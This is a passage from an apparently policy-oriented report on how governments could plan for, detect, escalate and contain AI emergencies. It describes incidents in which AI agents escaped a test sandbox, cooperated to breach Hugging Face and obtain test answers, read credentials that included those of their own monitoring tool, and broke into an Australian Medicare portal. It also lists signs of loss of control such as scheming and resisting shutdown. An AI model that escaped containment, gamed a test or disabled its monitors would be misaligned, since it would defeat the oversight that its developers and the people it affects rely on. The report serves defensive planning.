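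The government has since changed part of its approach. The register now describes the pandemic threat as "disease X", an unknown pathogen. In June 2026 UKHSA, the UK's health security agency, sorted health hazards into seven themes, most of them routes of transmission. The government also says it prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. It is unclear how far this has gone. In March 2026 the National Audit Office's *The UK’s resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that central government did not fully know whether different sectors would rely on specific or generic plans in a solar storm.

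### Choosing under deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on how likely different outcomes are, or even on which outcomes are possible. Planners can still look for robust choices, which do acceptably well in many futures rather than best in the most likely one.

Suppose a health ministry can afford one of two programmes. A stockpile of influenza drugs would save 100,000 lives in an influenza pandemic and none in any other. A tracing system would save 60,000 lives in any pandemic. The stockpile saves more lives on average only if the chance that the next pandemic is influenza is above 60 per cent. If experts' estimates of that chance range from 30 to 90 per cent, the tracing system is the robust choice, because it saves 60,000 lives whichever pandemic comes.

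Capability-based planning applies this idea to everything a government might need to do. American defence planners adopted it in 2001, when they could no longer build their forces around one known enemy and had to plan for how an enemy might fight. Britain tested 23 national response capabilities in 2026, but it had no set of AI scenarios to test them against.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to apply the method to AI. It starts with four classes of threat: loss of control, the use of AI to concentrate power in a few hands, biological threats and cyber threats. Each class has three either-or questions, called axes. For loss of control, they are whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The answers can combine in eight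 ways, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each combination. Where several fitted, they took the more severe.

The grid makes planners fill boxes they might otherwise have ignored. Without it, a team might write five versions of a single superintelligent system escaping from a laboratory and never consider many weaker systems at different companies corrupting financial records. Four full classes would contain 32 scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues mention 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some boxes seem to be empty.

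Next they listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target. For example, "contain" applied to "compute" means cutting off the computers that an AI system runs on. "Contain" applied to "models" is a separate capability, and a government might have one without the other.

The team then rated capabilities against scenarios. For each pairing, they found the earliest moment when three conditions all held: the need had arisen, a well-meaning government would know it should act, and the action could reach its target. After that, they answered five questions.

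| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (alters the course of the crisis) |
| Externalities | How much harm would the action itself do? | 1 (money and effort only) to 3 (severe or lasting harm) |

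If a scenario creates no need for a capability, the team leaves the other four answers blank. A capability that nobody could improvise in time stays in the assessment, but the government has to develop it before the emergency. Whether a capability is necessary matters only under some of the rules below. Mengesha and colleagues do not add the answers into a total. A government instead picks a decision rule and counts the scenarios in which each capability satisfies it:

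- **No-regret** counts scenarios where a capability is at least partly effective and does less than severe harm.
- **Decisive-only** requires the top score for effectiveness, again without severe harm.
- **Do-no-harm** accepts partial effectiveness, but only if using the capability costs nothing beyond money and effort.
- **Load-bearing** counts scenarios where a capability is at least partly effective and nothing could replace it.
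- **Worst-case** applies the load-bearing rule only to scenarios that threaten human existence.

### A worked example

The table below uses invented ratings for three capabilities in four scenarios. The first number in each cell is effectiveness and the second is externalities.

| Capability | An AI system copies itself across rented servers | AI agents in one data centre attack the power grid | Criminals use AI to wipe hospital records | Terrorists use AI to make a virus |
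|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise a lead agency | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Cut off data centres | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 1, 2 | Not applicable |
| Restore records from backups | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | Not applicable |

The lead agency ranks first under the no-regret rule because it helps in all four scenarios, while cutting off data centres and restoring records each help in two. It scores zero under the decisive-only rule, because good coordination never ends a crisis by itself. Cutting off data centres ranks first under that rule because it is decisive in two scenarios, while restoring records is decisive in one.

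Neither rule is the correct one. A government with little money might begin with a committee, the top choice under the no-regret rule, because it will almost certainly be useful. But if the government stopped there, it would have no way to switch off AI systems.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues ran a pilot but did not have time to complete the matrix. With 28 scenarios, one person rating all 65 capabilities would have to consider 1,820 pairings, with up to five answers for each. In the pilot, members of the team, rather than an outside panel, rated 13 of the capabilities, each at most twice. The team presents the results as an illustration of what the method could show and does not hold strongly to the ranking.

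Two coordination capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, led the ranking under nearly every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions satisfied in just 4 per cent of scenarios. Cutting off deployed AI systems satisfied it in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking is this stable, a government could start work before deciding how much risk it will accept.

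That conclusion is plausible for coordination, which costs little, but the agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it seems. Every rule except decisive-only counts capabilities that are at least partly effective, so the rules will often agree because of how they are defined. Counting scenarios also favours vaguely defined capabilities. "Mobilise institutions" describes something useful in almost any emergency, and an even vaguer capability, such as "respond well", would rank first. Planners can guard against this by defining each capability specifically enough that a test could show it is missing, such as getting the five largest cloud companies on one call within two hours.

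In the pilot, nine of the 13 capabilities were useful in at least one scenario that the team classed as a global catastrophe. The other four were useful only in scenarios that threatened human existence. All four were forms of containment, applied to computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. If this result holds, the capabilities needed only for the very worst cases form a short list that a ministry could cost.

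But 32 per cent is about nine of the 28 scenarios, and the team classed only seven as existential, so cutting off deployed systems was apparently also decisive in some scenarios it did not class as existential. These may be national emergencies, or cyber scenarios, which the team did not rate for severity. A government that doubts the existential scenarios might therefore still have reason to fund containment.

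### When one missing capability defeats the plan

Most worryingly, in some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were both helpful and impossible to replace, so a government lacking any one of them would fail. Responding to biological scenarios required far fewer.

Suppose a response needs 12 capabilities, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of working when needed. The chance that all 12 work is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28 per cent. For the whole response to have a 90 per cent chance of working, each capability would need a chance of more than 99 per cent.

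Funding a response programme one item at a time could therefore achieve almost nothing for years, because the saving in the break-even calculation stays near zero until the last essential piece is in place. A finance ministry should ask what the whole set costs, and either fund all of it or look for substitutes that make some of the pieces unnecessary. If there are two independent ways of cutting off a data centre, for example, the response doesn't depend on either one alone.

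The figure of 12 may be too low, because the team had not rated the other 52 capabilities and some of those could also be essential. It may also be too high. No state has ever fought an escaped AI system, so the raters were guessing which capabilities could replace others, and someone imagining a crisis can easily conclude that every part of the response is vital. The count also varied as much within a class of threat as between classes, so a planner should not assume that responding to every loss of control requires 12 capabilities.

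The team judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities would generally need to be prepared before an emergency. They put the gap between what a scenario required and what a competent government could improvise at 62 per cent for loss of control, compared with 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyber threats, where existing institutions can handle part of the response. These ratings assume a generic competent government, so each country would still have to check which capabilities it has.

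### How the choice of scenarios decides the answer

If planners rank capabilities by the number of scenarios in which each would be useful, whoever writes the list of scenarios influences the ranking. In the mid-2000s the US government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, from which the Department of Homeland Security derived a national list of capabilities. Twelve of the scenarios were about terrorism, and the others were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. A capability that was useful only against terrorists could score 12 out of 15, while one that was useful only in natural disasters could score at most three, even though hurricanes hit the country almost every year.

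Adding two more scenarios in which criminals wipe records, at a bank and at a tax office, has the same effect in the worked example. Although the danger hasn't changed, restoring records from backups is now decisive in three scenarios and overtakes cutting off data centres, which is still decisive in two.

Declaring the axes in advance makes this bias easier to see, but does not remove it. Mengesha and colleagues chose the four classes and the questions, and they favoured severe scenarios. No class is specifically for accidents in which many AI systems fail together. The team also compared their scenarios with five possible worlds that British officials had described for 2030. Every scenario could happen in at least two of those worlds, but most fitted one called "Take-off" better than one called "Slow Burn". A minister who expects AI to progress slowly could fairly object that the list assumes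 fast progress.

A related problem is that leaving the scenarios unweighted makes them all count equally, which is itself a judgement. In the worked example, an attack on hospital records counts as much as an AI system spreading out of control, even if the first is 50 times as likely and the second could kill a thousand times as many people. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that without explicit weights, the choice of scenarios determines how much each kind of failure counts, but they resist adding weights because that would bring back the predictions they wanted to avoid.

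Planners can avoid most of this difficulty by asking which weights would change the decision. Under the decisive-only rule, restoring records is the better choice than cutting off data centres if the hospital attack has more weight than the two scenarios on the left of the table combined. Officials who cannot agree on any probability may still agree on whether it does. If they cannot, they have identified the disagreement that affects the decision, and can consider paying for both measures.

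A government that plans by capability still has to judge likelihood, but its judgements can be much rougher than those a risk register needs, and it can see which of them affect the result. Capabilities are the better starting point for AI failures, because a register's scores for them would mostly be guesses. There is little reason to give up the scores for floods and heatwaves, which have long records.

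The list of scenarios also goes out of date. Mengesha and colleagues note that the American scenarios kept shaping the national list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. They recommend agreeing beforehand on signposts, which are observable developments after which officials must revisit the scenarios and the ratings. For AI, one signpost might be the first time a system copies itself to outside servers without permission.

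## Detecting an emergency and deciding who is in charge

None of these capabilities helps until somebody notices the emergency and somebody with authority decides to act. An organised response requires six steps: noticing that something is wrong, verifying that it is real, attributing it to a cause, reporting it to those who can help, declaring an emergency, and handing command to whoever will run the response. Two incidents in 2026 show roughly how long this takes now. Neither did great damage, so the delays mattered little, but a faster emergency would leave no time for them.

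### Two attacks and how people found out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no open route to the internet. The models found a route through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold answers to the test.

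OpenAI describes three earlier warnings in its technical report on the incident. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed Artifactory, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline and repaired it. Testing resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had grasped that the agents were cooperating, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

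The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. In less than 13 hours, the AI agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrative control across several clusters. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It began investigating its agents after an alert on 19 July about another break-in, this time into its own systems, and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July.

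The second incident happened earlier but came to light later. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions found a way to run commands on a Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI found the incident in August while reviewing old test runs, and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what officials did next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

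| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Victim knows of it | By 16 July | 11 September |
| Developer knows its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Developer tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns who did it | 21 July | 24 September |

### Noticing

The developer usually has the best view of what its systems are doing, but often has the least reason to tell anyone. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this detection asymmetry. Developers can see the dangerous behaviour but often cannot see the harm it does elsewhere, while the people who could judge the harm never see the behaviour. Organisations can also miss incidents on their own systems, as Services Australia did when it failed to notice a break-in on its server for 12 weeks.

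A developer's monitoring can fail too. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents inside OpenAI's network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. An AI system with access to the tool monitoring it might be able to switch that tool off. Planners should ask for at least one monitor that runs on separate machines, uses separate passwords, and alerts a second team.

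Since July, OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. The company says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it reached that conclusion after the breach, when it knew what to look for. RAND warns that models may behave differently when they are being tested, and that people can modify and run openly available models with little oversight.

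Someone outside the company might notice an emergency first. In April 1986, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive dust on their shoes and traced it to the Soviet Union, which admitted the Chernobyl accident that evening. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) applies the same idea to AI, exploring how analysts could use public information and reports of cyber threats to detect a loss of control without the developer's help. Hugging Face's announcement was a signal of this kind, published four days before OpenAI knew that it concerned OpenAI. Few plans cover detection. Gruetzemacher's framework for managing incidents, for example, excludes both detection and verification.

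Warning signs can also build up over months. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a think tank's paper from February 2026, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats such as a military build-up. Analysts first list what they would expect to see before the event, then record what they actually see. The paper proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend
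- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, after seeming to learn the right one
- gradually drifting away from the intended behaviour

Analysts then set a warning level according to where the signs appear and how often.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
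| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point the same way |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections fail, and harm is large |

The scale suits a national assessment that officials update every few months, but it would have been a poor guide on 27 June. The activity OpenAI's responders saw that day was inside a research environment, which on its own is level 1, but two weeks later agents from the same environment were inside another company's systems. The distinction between research and real use matters little once a system under test can reach the internet, so a planner who adopts the scale should treat any unauthorised outside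 connection as an incident in real use. Each level also needs assigned actions, so that everyone knows who has to do what when the level rises.

### Verifying, and the price of a false alarm

Staff who receive an alarm can make two mistakes. They can act on a false one or wait too long on a real one. Let *a* be the chance that the alarm is real, *F* the cost of acting when it is false, and *W* the extra damage from waiting when it is real. Acting at once is better when *a* × *W* is larger than (1 − *a*) × *F*, which means when

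*a* > *F* / (*F* + *W*).

If pausing one test for a day wastes $100,000 and ignoring a real escape costs $50 million, staff should pause the test when the chance of a real escape is above 1 in 500. Cutting off a region's data centres might waste $5 billion in a false alarm and avoid $50 billion of damage in a real emergency, so officials should wait until the chance of a real emergency is at least 1 in 11. A plan therefore needs several thresholds that allow cheap, reversible actions on weak evidence and drastic ones only on stronger evidence.

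When a danger is rare, an alarm is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a developer runs a million tests a day and one of them is dangerous. A monitor that nearly always catches the dangerous test, and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of the others, still produces about 100 false alarms for each real one, so any given alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. On the figures above, that justifies pausing the test but not interfering with the data centres. If a second check clears 99 of every 100 false alarms, the chance rises to about 50 per cent, which justifies both. The checks have to be independent, because two monitors that make the same mistakes are little better than one.

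OpenAI's new procedure fits this reasoning. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the test carried on by default. However, the responders on 27 June had worked out what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered. A rule about false alarms would help in such a case only if staff could no longer dismiss an alert by saying that it came from a test.

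Governments are slower, partly because they must verify other people's reports. OpenAI's email reached a public inbox for security tips at 2.42 am on a Thursday. The agency's security team found it during a daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours later, began verifying it after the weekend, and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The team took the portal offline at 6 pm that day, more than five and a half days after the email arrived.

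The email also said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later OpenAI published a fuller account which, as quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. By then officials had rated the incident's impact "low", partly because of the first account. A government that cannot inspect a developer's logs has to rely on the developer's account of what happened, and even an honest first account may be wrong.

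### Attributing the attack

Attribution means working out who or what caused an incident. RAND tested how much it matters in a set of exercises called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs from 2025. In each, 11 to 14 people played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis.

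In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, are spreading through networks worldwide, and have begun to take over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

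The players' advice depended on whom they blamed, and the options were incompatible:

- If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to move forces to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before it spread.

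A president who chose the first option and was wrong would have started a military confrontation with the country whose help mattered most.

The exercise is good evidence about how such a discussion might go, but weak evidence about which capabilities would work. Current or former senior officials filled only seven of the 50 seats across the four runs, while analysts filled 33. Attribution was also bound to come up, because the designers left the culprit out of the first half and asked players to consider it. The sharp conflict between the preferred responses is a more informative result.

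Players looked for actions that made sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They called these no-regret options, though isolating a data centre by mistake would hurt everyone who relies on it. They also asked for a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly. Many noted that the people with the skills to do this are mostly employed by private companies.

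Identifying the source of the Hugging Face attack took nine days from its start and depended on luck. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation, so for days each company had held only part of the evidence. The search might have taken much longer if the agents had not set off a second alarm on 19 July.

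The wait could have been far shorter if there had been somewhere to share information. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that the attack was over and the FBI knew about it before OpenAI noticed anything. OpenAI said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. A government could require large developers to keep a staffed desk that confirms within an hour whether a given address, account or piece of code belongs to them. An attacked company or the police could then ask all the developers at once. This would quickly rule out the most likely owners, though it would not identify a model that criminals had stolen or one that nobody admits to running.

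### When to escalate

Since attribution can take a week or more, the decision to raise the alarm should not depend on it. Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria for this reason. They point out that countries must report certain diseases to the World Health Organization whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

Their framework uses a series of checks to decide whether an incident needs an international response, a lower-level alert or nothing. Assessors first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls outside the rules, as military uses may. Three kinds of event then go straight to the highest level of response, even if nobody has been hurt: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the files that make up the model), and the developer's loss of control over a system. For anything else, assessors look for earlier incidents with the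 same root cause and judge them together. They then score the harm from 1 to 5 and ask whether containing it requires other countries' help or whether the damage is permanent. Finally, they check whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that others share.

The designers tried the framework on ten real incidents. Five warranted international escalation, two warranted an alert, and three were dismissed. The framework worked best where one identifiable event did severe harm, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign that used an AI coding tool. The designers scored the incidents themselves and acknowledge that other assessors might disagree.

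Existing laws did worse, in the team's view, for four reasons. Most triggers require confirmed harm, which comes too late if a system has escaped but not yet caused any. Assessors look at incidents one at a time, so they can miss harm that comes mostly from volume, as it did with an AI image tool that made about 6,700 sexualised fakes an hour. Some thresholds are too vague to test and others are very high, such as California's, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Finally, the laws are written for distinct events, so they miss continuous harms, such as chatbots' effects on vulnerable users. For these, the team proposes watching for an unusual rise above the normal level, as banks do with fraud, because an alarm that is always on would be useless.

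The framework has its own weakness in emergencies. Its first gate is whether AI was a cause, and nobody could have known that in the first half of Robot Insurgency. The team dismissed an alleged plot to make the poison ricin partly because no one had confirmed that AI played a role. The framework allows for different levels of confidence about the cause, and an emergency plan should require only a low level for severe events.

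Australian officials graded the Medicare incident by its damage, which was slight, and handled it no faster than a minor fault. If they had also considered that a developer had lost control of its agent, the incident would probably have gone straight to the highest level. Incidents need two grades, one for the harm so far and one for the extent of any loss of control.

### Who has to report, and how fast

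Reporting AI incidents was mostly voluntary in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report but currently decided for themselves whether to do so, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Existing duties vary widely in how quickly they require incidents to be reported.

| Place | What companies must report | Deadline |
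|---|---|---|
| California (law in force since January 2026) | Critical safety incidents with the largest models, to the state's emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York (from January 2027) | Safety incidents with the largest models, to a new state office | 72 hours |
| European Union | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models on the market, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that follow the EU's code of practice |
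| China (since November 2025) | Serious cyber incidents of any kind, to the authorities | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| United Kingdom, US federal government | No general duty specific to AI | None |

In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The separate duty to report serious incidents with those systems has little to apply to until then. Article 55 of the AI Act still requires companies to report serious incidents with general-purpose models. But The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the internal model that played the main part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI might have had to report the smaller part played by a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was already on sale. A law meant to give early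 warning should cover models from the start of testing, when developers know least about them.

California's law does not exempt unreleased models, but most of its reporting requirements apply only after someone has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues identify one that does not, which covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. Even where the law applies, the report goes to an office in California, so the law would not have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

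A hypothetical example shows what the deadlines mean in a fast emergency. One system escapes, and the number of copies doubles every day. The growth rate is invented, and a real system would at some point run out of computers.

| Delay | Length | Copies by the end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new target, from warning sign to pause | 1 hour | 1 |
| Email waiting in Services Australia's inbox | 36 hours | 3 |
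| New York's deadline | 72 hours | 8 |
| Start of the Hugging Face attack to attribution | 9 days | 512 |
| California's standard deadline | 15 days | About 33,000 |
| OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare incident to its email | 29 days | More than 500 million |

Responders could track down eight copies one by one, but they would have to shut down whole networks to stop 33,000. The agents at Hugging Face finished their work in less than 13 hours, so they could have repeated it 27 times before California's standard deadline.

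Very short deadlines lead to mistakes in early reports, and a flood of trivial reports can bury the important one. Governments can reduce these problems by asking for reports in stages. The first might come within an hour and give only what the company has seen, what it has stopped and whom to call, with a full account days later. Companies also need to be able to correct the first report without penalty. In aviation, pilots and airlines are encouraged to report near misses by investigations that don't assign blame, and Australia seems to be moving the same way with AI. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties.

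On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident. One recommendation asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It sets no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Some reports nevertheless described it as a new reporting duty. The government plans to put a bill before parliament in 2027.

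A report also has to reach someone who will read it. HeadTopics reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before OpenAI sent its email to the public inbox. The company had access to ministers, but it either had no agreed emergency number or did not use one. Exchanging such numbers, and ringing them once a month to check that somebody answers, would cost almost nothing.

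### Declaring an emergency

RAND found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without one, whoever has the information must decide whether to declare an emergency, and that person may have good reasons to wait. A false declaration is embarrassing and expensive, and a junior official who makes one may not get a second chance.

Nobody in Canberra faced that choice, because the incident had been rated "low." Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. When asked that day whether anyone had involved the institute, the agency's security chief said no and explained that he had concentrated on verifying and fixing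 the problem. That was reasonable for an ordinary cyber incident, but the institute was the body most likely to ask whether the same model was still running and what else it had done.

Most governments could declare an emergency under general laws. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to communications, money or energy. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and ministers must show that existing laws are too slow or too weak. No government has used this power. It would suit an AI system that was already disrupting the electricity grid, but is less suited to the first hours after a system escapes, when a shutdown would do the most good and the only evidence might be a developer's logs.

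China has gone further in writing AI into its general plans. The 2025 revision of its National Emergency Response Plan names AI security among the risks officials should prepare for. A technical guide issued the same year by the country's cybersecurity standards committee sets out how providers of generative AI should grade incidents, monitor for them and respond. The guide is advisory and deals more with services that companies offer to the public than with a system that has escaped from a laboratory. Neither document shows how fast Chinese officials would act, but the guide does give providers a common scale for reporting incidents to them.

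A threshold written in advance can protect the person who has to decide whether to declare an emergency. A plan might, for example, require the duty officer to declare a provisional emergency if a developer cannot account for a copy of an advanced model within two hours. Staff would then open phone lines, wake the right people and preserve evidence. The provisional emergency would end automatically after a day unless a minister extended it. The plan should also include a message cancelling the emergency. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the public of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had not prepared one.

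### Handing over command

At first the developer is in charge, because only its staff know how its systems work and have the passwords. OpenAI says it will now decide in advance who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify the people affected and approve a restart. It has also chosen to stop some work since the incidents, without an order from any outside official.

A government that takes command will still need the company's engineers. It takes over the right to decide, which matters most when the company's interests differ from the public's. A company might want to keep a system running to study it, or delay telling its customers. Officials' interests can also differ from the public's. After the minister's office worried that OpenAI might make the matter public first, the security chief at Services Australia said he would seek agreement that the company would publish nothing without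 mutual consent. Avoiding panic may justify a short silence, but other agencies with the same weakness cannot fix it unless they know about it.

Australia's government had little power to insist on anything. The Signals Directorate had to arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, and as of 17 September the earliest available date was five days away. The federal police opened no investigation because, HeadTopics reports, nobody had formally reported a crime. Because the company cooperated and the incident was minor, the only consequence was delay.

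In the United States, a 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, divides responsibility for major cyber incidents. The FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victims, and the Director of National Intelligence's office supplies intelligence. This arrangement assumes a human attacker whom the FBI can pursue. It is less clear who would lead if the attacker were a company's own software and the most urgent job were to make the company stop it. In October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment gives agencies and companies one person to call, but it does not in itself create the power to demand a company's logs or order a shutdown. Congress would have to grant that power, or the president would have to find it in existing emergency laws, preferably before a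 crisis.

A workable handover needs a plan, written beforehand, that names the lead official and two deputies, lists the orders the lead may give and under which law, sets the conditions that end the emergency, and provides a way to communicate if ordinary networks are unsafe. In one run of Robot Insurgency, players realised that the rogue agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks their whole response depended on.

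An escaped AI system can spread to countries where whoever is in charge of the national response has no authority. In all four runs, the players wanted a private line to Beijing about rogue AI, set up before any crisis. The United States and China took a step towards one in September 2026, when the United States announced an AI-incident channel after Trump met President Xi Jinping. Such a channel would be most useful in the situation that opens Robot Insurgency, where each side may suspect the other and a quick denial, with evidence, could prevent a war.

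The United States or China might not answer the other's call in an AI emergency. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The two governments can make an answer more likely by agreeing now on what counts as an incident, which duty officers will take the call, and what technical evidence each could share without revealing its secrets.

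## Stopping an AI system that is out of control

Whoever takes command of an AI emergency will usually order containment first, which means cutting off the computers, networks or power that the system needs to keep operating or spreading. Gruetzemacher lists five things that an AI system would depend on to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and the power supply. They are roughly in order of how much harm people would suffer from losing them, from inconvenience to a data centre's customers to deaths if a national grid were switched off.

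### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher chooses the method of containment based on whether the system is working against the people trying to stop it. In an accidental loss of control, the system isn't resisting them. Thousands of AI agents might react to each other too fast for anyone to follow, or compete automatically for electricity or money until little is left. Separating the agents ends the problem, so he recommends circuit breakers, which engineers install in advance and which trigger without human approval. A company might limit how many decisions an agent can make in a minute, or install a switch that halts a whole facility when activity passes a set level. Circuit breakers are quick to reset, so a false alarm causes little disruption.

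If the system resists, officials escalate through a series of increasingly severe steps, each needing approval from someone more senior than the last. They keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher borrows this escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, where it also served to signal resolve. Here its main purpose is to keep the response in proportion and make clear who may authorise it.

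Regulators could require circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, because stock markets and electricity grids already have them. Escalation is harder to prepare, since a government has to decide in advance who may cut off national networks.

Responders may not know which kind of emergency they face, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how to tell. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been trying to get the answers to a test, not power over anyone, but they cooperated to get past barriers that people had set up. A sensible default would be to let circuit breakers trip whatever the cause, then require a senior person's approval to reset them until someone has ruled out resistance by the AI. This would make interruptions after ordinary faults longer.

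Circuit breakers should also fail safe, so that the AI system is disconnected if the mechanism breaks or someone tampers with it.

### From one facility to national infrastructure

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Measures | Who would decide | Harm from the measure | What success depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
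| 0 | Pause a test, isolate a system, switch off one data centre | The developer or the data centre's operator | Lost work and interrupted services | The system has not spread beyond the facility |
| 1 | Shut down cloud regions, cut networks, disable robots | National authorities, with companies carrying out the orders | Severe disruption to businesses and supply chains | Authorities can identify and reach the computers it uses |
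| 2 | Shut down power and production across a country or more | The highest political leaders | Loss of medical care, food and water, possibly for billions of people | The system cannot keep going without what people have switched off |

The step from Class 0 to Class 1 is likely to be abrupt. A system that has spread beyond one data centre will probably be in more than two or three, so officials may have to go from closing a building to disrupting a region's networks. If their plan assumes a gradual progression, they could find themselves without a usable order ready.

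Gruetzemacher thinks that automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. But he thinks a breaker with an extreme threshold might be useful in emergencies where people can no longer give orders. He also admits that the boundaries between classes are vague, so a government adopting the scheme would have to write its own list of who must approve each measure.

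### Trading halts and reactor shutdowns

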